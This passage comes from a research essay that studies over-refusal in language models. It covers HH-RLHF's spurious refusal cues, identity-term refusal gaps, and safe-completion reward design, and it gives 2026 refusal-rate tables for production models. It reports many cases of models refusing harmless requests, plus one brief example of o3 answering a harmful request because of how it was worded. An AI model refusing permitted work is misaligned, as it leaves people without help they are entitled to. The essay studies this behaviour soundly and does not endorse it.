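Adding the red-team half made the models refuse many unsafe requests and between a sixth and a third of safe ones. It also reduced toxic output. When GPT-2 continued toxic text 25 times, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 54% after training on the helpfulness half and 16% after training on both halves.

Some of the replies counted as refusals expressed confusion instead, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full dataset apologised, said it didn't understand the question and asked the user to rephrase it. The version trained on the helpfulness half answered the question. One would expect such apologies from a model that had imitated the many confused winning replies in the red-team half.

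Phrase matching can substantially overestimate or underestimate refusal rates. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared it with the verdicts of two judge models on several thousand prompts. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by phrase matching and 20.9% according to the judges. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 7.0% and 11.5%, respectively.

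Whether a model refuses a safe prompt can depend on the social group the prompt mentions. Chehbouni and colleagues took 25 safe prompts about discrimination from XSTest and put each of the 50 identity terms into every one. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Since the prompts were otherwise the same, the identity term must have caused the difference. The pattern broadly follows the data, in which "young" and "older" are more closely associated with the helpfulness half.

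Filtering lowered the refusal rate for almost all of these terms, which supports the idea that the model had learned the association from HH-RLHF. The XSTest results for the filtered data are weaker evidence. GPT-2's refusal rate fell by 11 points on safe prompts but also by 12 points on unsafe ones, so filtering mostly made it refuse less often in general. Pythia's refusal rate on safe prompts rose slightly. With only one reported model per combination, differences of a few points could be chance variation between training runs.

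The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the correlation between prompt type and objective. Going from the helpfulness half to the full dataset adds hostile prompts, harmlessness labels and thousands of confused replies at once. The extra refusals clearly come from the red-team half, but any of these three additions could be responsible.

### Legitimate information or the marks of a collection

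An assistant should treat a request for an omelet recipe differently from a request for somebody's home address. On one reading, a model trained on HH-RLHF has learned only to do this, and a reward model that ignored the prompt would be worse. Bai and colleagues took roughly this view of their final assistants, which they describe as both very helpful and much less harmful than assistants trained for helpfulness alone. The differences of 28 to 37 points in the full-data rows above also fit this reading, because XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts use similar wording.

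On the other reading, the model follows the theory section's surface rule, so it refuses harmless requests that look hostile and grants harmful ones that look ordinary. The identity-term results are a clear example of the first mistake. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives an example of the second from o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests. Given two prompts for the same information about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the blunter one. This shows that wording can decide whether the model answers, but it doesn't show that a preference dataset was the cause.

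The two readings are closer than they seem, because a clue can be quite accurate in the training data and misleading in use. Suppose a group's name occurs ten times as often in red-team prompts as in assistance prompts, and that red-team prompts make up 26% of the data. The probability that a prompt containing the name is a red-team prompt is

$$\frac{0.26 \times 10}{0.26 \times 10 + 0.74} \approx 78\%.$$

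If only 1% of the public's prompts are hostile, and the name is still ten times as common in those, the same calculation gives a 9% chance that a prompt containing the name is hostile. With the win rates from the theory section's worked example, the reward model would learn a margin for complying of −0.69 on such prompts. That margin fits the training data, but +1.07 would suit the people actually using the assistant.

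To tell the readings apart in an assistant, one could write each request in four versions, harmful and harmless, each with and without surface features typical of the red-team data. If the assistant has learned what developers intend, its refusals should depend on the harm and hardly at all on those features. The identity-term test does part of this by holding the request fixed and changing one feature, and GPT-2 did badly on it. XSTest does another part. Neither covers harmful requests in innocent wording, where failure is more dangerous.

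Even a complete test of this kind would show only what an assistant responds to. To link its mistakes to the correlation, researchers would need to train two assistants on the same prompts and replies, with labels from the same source, one at ρ = 1.0 and the other at ρ = 0.5. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied ρ in this way for reward models, and their relabelled pairs could also be used to train assistants.

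### Choosing a score by the prompt, or judging the reply

Developers can also decide for themselves how the prompt should affect the score. *Llama 2* used a hand-written rule that applied the safety score to responses to tagged prompts. A developer can check which prompts carry the tag and adjust a visible rule like this, but can do neither when the switch is learned inside a reward model.

Prompts and objectives were linked in Meta's data much as they were in Anthropic's, because Meta had annotators write their own prompts and, for safety, instructed them to focus on adversarial ones. But Meta also recorded whether each reply was safe. In 18% of the safety pairs only the preferred reply was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was.

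The pairs with two safe replies matter most for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. When a harmless prompt carries the tag, only the safety model's score counts. An answer and a refusal are both safe, so the model has to rank them by something other than safety. Meta found that including 10% helpfulness data in the safety model's training made it more accurate on these pairs. It was still less accurate than the helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs. Where annotators had called the winner "significantly better", the safety model was right 64.6% of the time and the helpfulness model 80.7%. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite their earlier case study of Llama 2, which found a more pronounced trade-off between safety and helpfulness for some demographic groups than for others.

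OpenAI took another route in 2025 with safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5. One reward model gives a reply a safety score $s$ and another gives it a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining the problem and offering a safe alternative. The next table uses invented scores to show how the rule works.

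| Request | Reply | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Detailed answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous | Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Dangerous | Refusal with safe advice | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Harmless but alarming | Full answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmless but alarming | Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A flat refusal earns little after either kind of request, so the easy high score that Bai and colleagues described is gone.

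The prompt still affects the reward because both reward models take it as input. The method also applies to prompts that already have a safety category. If a user states an intention to do harm, OpenAI's policy calls for a polite refusal even when the information would otherwise be allowed. A safety model that misclassified a harmless request as dangerous would still give the full answer a low score. Multiplying the two scores rewards better replies, but it doesn't guarantee that the model recognises harm correctly.

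OpenAI tested safe-completion training on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intention was unclear and about equally safe otherwise, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale gives a flat refusal the lowest score and a reply with safety advice at least one point more, so the gain mostly shows that the model did what its training rewarded. The gain was small on benign prompts, where over-refusal would show up.

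The human ratings are more persuasive, because the reviewers used their own judgement without seeing OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins, but those two models differ in many other ways.

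Later research has moved in the same direction, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on refusals that include explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method changes the content of a refusal but not the decision to refuse, so it would make a mistaken refusal more pleasant without preventing it.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Jordan ran six production models on several public test sets in August 2026 and counted a reply as a refusal only when two judge models agreed. For Opus 5, the table also lists the share of prompts that a separate classifier blocked before the model could finish a reply.

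| Model | XSTest, safe | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, blocked | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, refused | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
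| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

On the safe XSTest prompts, these models refuse less than 3% of the time, compared with 16% to 34% for the models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained on the full HH-RLHF data. This improvement provides little evidence about the correlation, because current models are far more capable, their training differs in many ways, and XSTest has been public since 2023. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, two newer sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, still draw many refusals.

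Another of Jordan's experiments suggests that the remaining refusals depend on more than alarming topics. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models then complied every time in 263 of these cases. A model that reacted only to the topic would have kept refusing. However, the rewriting also changed the wording, which could account for some of the effect.

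Averages also hide large differences between subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of benign biology prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, though the benign set had only 12 prompts, each run five times. Framing greatly changed refusal rates for some other models. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of all the paper's prompts, including harmful ones, in the baseline version and 86.7% under one alternative framing.

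By contrast, Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Over-refusal is harder to avoid in computer security. In Anthropic's tests with the coding tool Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Some of this caution is deliberate and has nothing to do with preference data. Half of Opus 5's refusals in Jordan's tests came from the classifier, and no change to the model's preference training would remove those. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to the older Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in one index of economically useful work, mostly science questions. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced false alarms but chose a wide safety margin on computer security, knowing that its classifiers would still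 block some harmless uses.
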